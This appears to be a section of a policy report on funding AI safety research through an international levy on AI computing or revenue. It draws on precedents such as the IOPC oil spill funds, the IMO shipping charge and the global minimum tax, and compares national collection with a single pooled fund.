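An AI levy could borrow this rule. If countries agreed on a minimum of 1 percent of data-center receipts and one of them charged 0.4 percent, the operator's home country would collect the remaining 0.6 percent. But the Trump administration rejected the global deal in January 2025, and a year later the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parents from both top-up rules. An AI levy with the same exemption would miss Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and the biggest cloud companies.

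### Billing oil companies by the ton

The International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds already do much of what a pooled AI levy would have to do, on a far smaller scale. They pay people harmed by tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance isn't enough. The main one, the 1992 Fund, has 123 member states, according to their *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

According to IOPC Funds (2025), any company that receives more than 150,000 metric tons of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year has to contribute. Each year the members decide how much the fund needs, and the fund divides that sum by the total tons received and bills the companies directly. In 2025 it asked for £8 million to cover running costs and smaller claims, or about half a penny a ton, and separate levies for three spills brought the total to £34.5 million. A refinery that received 10 million tons every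 year would owe about £236,000 in total.

The fund also returns what it doesn't spend. It levied £78 million for the *Nakhodka* spill off Japan in 1997 and later paid back £38.3 million. Companies can't avoid the charge by landing oil in a non-member country and moving it overland into a member country, because the fund still counts it. For AI, the equivalent would be to count computing that a non-member's data centers sell into a member country.

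Companies have paid 99.58 percent of everything the 1992 Fund has ever levied, according to ISCO's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*, which covers the November 2025 sessions. Governments have been less reliable at reporting contributing oil. IOPC Funds' *Unreported contributing oil* (2026) lists 30 member states with incomplete reports at the end of 2025, including the Dominican Republic, which was 26 years behind. The fund delays compensation to government bodies in countries that are two or more years late, and since 2023 it has been able to bill companies using estimates. A research fund could withhold grants in the same way, but that wouldn't deter a country rich enough to own most of the chips.

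The biggest difference between the international oil spill fund and an AI fund is which countries would need to belong. India received 17 percent of the oil that counted toward contributions in 2024, and Japan and South Korea about 10 percent each, according to IOPC Funds' *Contributing oil received in the calendar year 2024* (2026). The United States isn't a member because it has its own spill fund, and China takes part only through Hong Kong. The oil fund can operate without them because so much oil goes to other countries, but an AI fund financed by a levy on computing would lose most of its base.

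### The stalled shipping charge

The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has come close to creating a worldwide charge with a common fund. In April 2025 its members approved draft rules under which ships would pay for greenhouse gas emissions above set limits. The United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the charge, and in October 2025 members accepted a Saudi motion to delay the decision by a year, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). On December 4, 2026 they delayed it again. Most countries had supported the design, including the fund, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

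Members will now discuss a weaker text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text* (2026) reports that companies could invest in projects to cut shipping emissions, and earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. One delegate said that "no one really knows how it is supposed to work." Talks resume in April, and the measures couldn't start before 2029. A similar compromise on AI would let developers fund their own safety research instead of paying the levy. Like a tax credit, this would give them a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety research.

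Since 2024 the EU has made shipping companies buy permits for their emissions, including half the emissions from voyages between its ports and foreign ones. It could do this alone because ships have to come to Europe to deliver their cargo. It has similar leverage over American AI developers because they have customers in Europe, as long as it is willing to risk retaliatory US tariffs.

### Could pause declarations double as tax returns?

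If the United States and China agreed to a broad pause, each would want proof that the other was complying. They would probably have to declare their large data centers and the chips in them, and let inspectors check. Those declarations would include nearly all the information needed to levy a yearly charge on installed chips. With 40 million H100-equivalents in the world, a charge of $25 on each would raise $1 billion a year.

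This argument strongly supports a levy on chips or chip-hours, but not one on revenue or profits, which inspectors have no reason to examine. Its strength also depends on the kind of pause. A narrow pause might require companies to declare only their largest training runs, which would leave most chips uncounted. A chip halt would need the most complete count, since inspectors would have to detect new machines.

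The levy could make the declarations less honest, but probably not by much. At $25 a chip, a country's companies would save $2.5 million a year by hiding 100,000 chips. At the $250 a chip needed for the higher target, they would save $25 million. A government that hid that many chips would almost certainly be doing it to train a model.

Secrecy is a bigger difficulty. Countries might be less willing to make declarations if they expected a foreign fund to use the figures to send bills. National collection avoids most of this problem, because each government would tax its companies using its own declaration. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes a little further by making countries pay for international inspection of the storage and destruction of the chemical weapons they declare. That charge covers only the cost of inspection, not research.

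The declarations would also come late. Negotiators would first have to finish the agreement, and the first counts would contain mistakes, so a levy that relied on them might raise nothing in the first year of a pause.

### Could the host countries block the levy or keep the money?

*Position* considers the objection that the United States and China could veto an AI tax that smaller countries wanted. It answers that a coalition would be harder to stop, noting that the EU passed its data-protection and AI laws despite American opposition. But those laws regulate companies rather than tax them, and the 100 percent tariff threat was about taxes.

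A coalition could meet the lower target of $1 billion without the hosts. If its customers account for a quarter of the $200 billion spent on AI, and companies avoid 10 to 30 percent of the levy, the rate would need to be 2.2 to 2.9 percent, close to the rates of existing digital services taxes. The higher target would need a rate of 22 to 29 percent, which isn't realistic. The hosts could therefore block a $1 billion levy only by retaliating, and whether that worked would depend on how much trade each member was prepared to risk.

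A government that ordered a pause would have little reason to veto research meant to make use of the pause. The veto is a more serious problem if other countries want a pause and the United States doesn't.

Host countries are more likely to keep the money than to block the levy. If they spent it on safety research and published the results, other countries would still benefit, because a method for catching a deceptive model in California would also work in Paris. But a government whose economy depends on AI companies would be choosing who studies them, and it might classify the most worrying findings.

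Each country also has a reason to let others pay, since everyone benefits from safer models. That reason should be weak for the United States at the lower target of $1 billion. This is about 0.003 percent of its annual output of about $30 trillion, and the money would go toward reducing a danger to its own citizens.

### National collection or one fund?

Under national collection, each country charges at least an agreed minimum rate, keeps the money and promises to spend it on safety research. Congress could pass its part as an ordinary tax law, and neither the United States nor China would have to send money to a body that the other helps to run. The promise is the weak point, because a government could count research it was already paying for, much as Superfund's new taxes partly replaced its regular budget. Small countries would raise very little. One with 50,000 H100-equivalents would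 get $1.25 million a year from a $25 charge on each, which might pay for a few researchers.

A single fund would let independent researchers apply for money without depending on one government's goodwill. But the oil funds pay claims under fairly fixed rules, whereas a research fund would have to choose between projects. Its members would argue about who gets to choose, and the biggest contributor would expect the most say.

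The biggest payer might also want a discount. When the oil funds added a supplementary fund for very large spills, its rules at first limited any country's contributions to 20 percent of the total. Japan received 32 percent of the oil in 2005, so companies in the other member states paid 17 percent more per ton in the 2006 levy, which was based on 2005 oil. Suppose the United States had 75 percent of the chips and insisted on the same limit for a $1 billion fund. Its companies would pay $200 million instead of $750 million, and everyone else would pay $800 million instead of $250 million, more than three times as much per chip.

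National tax offices can collect for a common fund. South Africa's revenue service, for example, collects that country's oil contributions (SARS, *International Oil Pollution Compensation Fund*, 2026). So countries could agree on a minimum rate, collect the tax themselves and pass on a small fixed share, perhaps 10 percent. At the lower target, that would give the fund $100 million a year, about twice what the 1992 Fund levied for 2025. The fund could pay for things every participant needs but none would trust another to build alone, such as tools for checking that a pause is holding.
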